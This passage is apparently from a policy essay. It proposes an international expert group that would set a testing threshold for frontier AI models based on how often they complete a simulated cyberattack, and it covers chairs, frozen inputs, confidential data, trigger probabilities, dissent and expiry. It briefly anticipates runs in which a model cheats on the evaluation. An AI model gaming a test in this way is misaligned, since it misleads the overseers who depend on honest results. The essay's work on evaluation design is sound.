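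**The responsible group.** A chair from a country with frontier developers would know the technology and get responses from the people contacted, but a chair from elsewhere would be easier to trust. The UN pairs co-chairs from a developed and a developing country, and the group could similarly pair one from a country with frontier developers and one from a country without them. Likely victims, such as banks and hospitals, should also have seats in the group.

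### Freezing the inputs

By the end of month three, the group would fix the simulated network, the number of runs, the computing budget, the software around the model, and the rule for runs in which the model cheats. As at the ITU, freezing these inputs early stops teams from adjusting them to suit their results, but AI models keep improving after the freeze. At the rate METR measured, time horizons would grow almost sixfold in the nine months between the freeze and the end of the round.

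The group could deal with this by freezing the method and leaving the list of models open until month seven. If its members couldn't agree on an input, the chairs would choose a baseline value, and any team could also run the analysis with the value it prefers. This would give the chairs a lot of influence, but without it one delegation could stop the work by refusing to agree.

If three teams each ran six models 50 times, the 900 runs would cost about $76,500 at AISI's estimate for Claude Opus, far less than the teams' salaries.

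### Company studies and secret data

The ITU accepts studies from companies, and there are good reasons to do the same for AI, since developers know their models best and have the only data on how people misuse them. But developers also gain from a high threshold, or from a low one that burdens smaller rivals. A reasonable rule would let companies submit studies if they use the frozen inputs and show the group their full transcripts, but would not count those studies towards the required three.

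The three teams should be independent of the developers and of one another. Each team would submit its results before seeing the others', so that readers could see how much results differ between teams. The joint result for Kimi K3 didn't show this. At least one team should come from China, and one from a country with no frontier developer.

Whether to accept confidential data is a harder choice. Anyone could check the group's work if it used only public data, but it would miss unreleased models and the companies' records of misuse. If it also used confidential data, readers would have to trust the people who had seen it. GCSP expects governments to keep some evaluations classified, while scientists standardise others for open use. The US process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" is classified, so an American team might be unable to share even the list of those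 models.

The group could require every method in the report to rest on evidence that all its members can see. If two teams had examined secret data separately, it could widen or narrow the range around a result, but it could not be the sole basis for a threshold. This rule would lose some information, but it would stop a government from winning an argument with evidence that nobody else is allowed to read.

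### From results to methods

The report might offer three methods. Under "no change", each government and developer would keep its own rules. Under the second, a model would go to independent testers if it completed the simulated attack at least once in 50 runs. The third would require at least five successes. The chance of triggering a test depends on how often the model really succeeds:

| True success rate | At least one success in 50 | At least five in 50 |
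|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 92% | 10% |
| 10% | over 99% | 57% |
| 20% | nearly 100% | 98% |

The strict method would send many weak models for testing. The looser one would fail more than four times in ten to catch a model with a 10% success rate. An attacker who could make 50 independent attempts with that model would almost certainly succeed at least once, if the target were as poorly defended as the simulated one. That favours the strict method, but a government that wants to spare small developers the delay could reasonably prefer the looser one. Negotiators should make that choice, using a table that experts fill in.

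**Dissent.** The UN panel presents its report as a "broad consensus" and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. This protects the experts from pressure, but readers can't tell who disagrees with what. Statements under each government's name would be clearer, though they might commit delegations to a position before the bargaining starts. The group could instead record which input to the calculation each objector disputes. The objector would propose another value and show how the result changes, with help from the group's staff if it had no laboratory. Objections of principle, which can't be expressed as a recalculation, would go in a short separate statement.

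### What the result would bind

Like those at the ITU, the study would bind nobody. Any later agreement between states could be a political promise, a treaty or a condition for selling models in their markets. The US order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing, so for now Washington could probably sign only a voluntary agreement. The 30 days of access the order offers would also limit how long the independent tests could take.

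A voluntary agreement is quicker to reach and more countries can join, but a developer under commercial pressure can abandon it. It would still have some influence, because the companies that signed the Seoul commitments could base their thresholds on an international agreement. Its threshold would also be less demanding than most that have been proposed, since crossing it would lead to a test rather than a ban.

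### When the threshold expires or reopens

A threshold with no end date would give developers certainty, but companies could end up defending it after its assumptions had become outdated, as they have with the EPFD limits. An end date would force governments to review the threshold, but it would also let opponents simply wait for it to expire.

The UN's own arrangements have this weakness. The resolution leaves the future of the Dialogue and the panel to the review in September 2027. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. If governments can't agree to extend it, opponents of the Dialogue will get their way without winning a vote.

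States could have a new round of studies start automatically every 12 months and keep the existing testing threshold in force until they agreed on a replacement. An outdated threshold would mostly cause unnecessary tests, which would add expense and some delay, whereas if the threshold lapsed, dangerous models could be released untested. Keeping a ban in force by default would be harder to justify, because an outdated ban could keep useful models off the market for years.

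Some events should reopen the question sooner:

- Every model released in the past six months crosses the threshold, so that it no longer separates one model from another.
- A model below the threshold plays a substantial part in a serious attack.
- New tests change a model's estimated success rate by more than an agreed factor, such as two.

States would also have to decide who can declare that one of these has happened. If any one government could do it, the threshold might never be settled for long, but requiring consensus would give every government a veto. Three governments acting together might be a workable minimum, including at least one whose country has no frontier developer.
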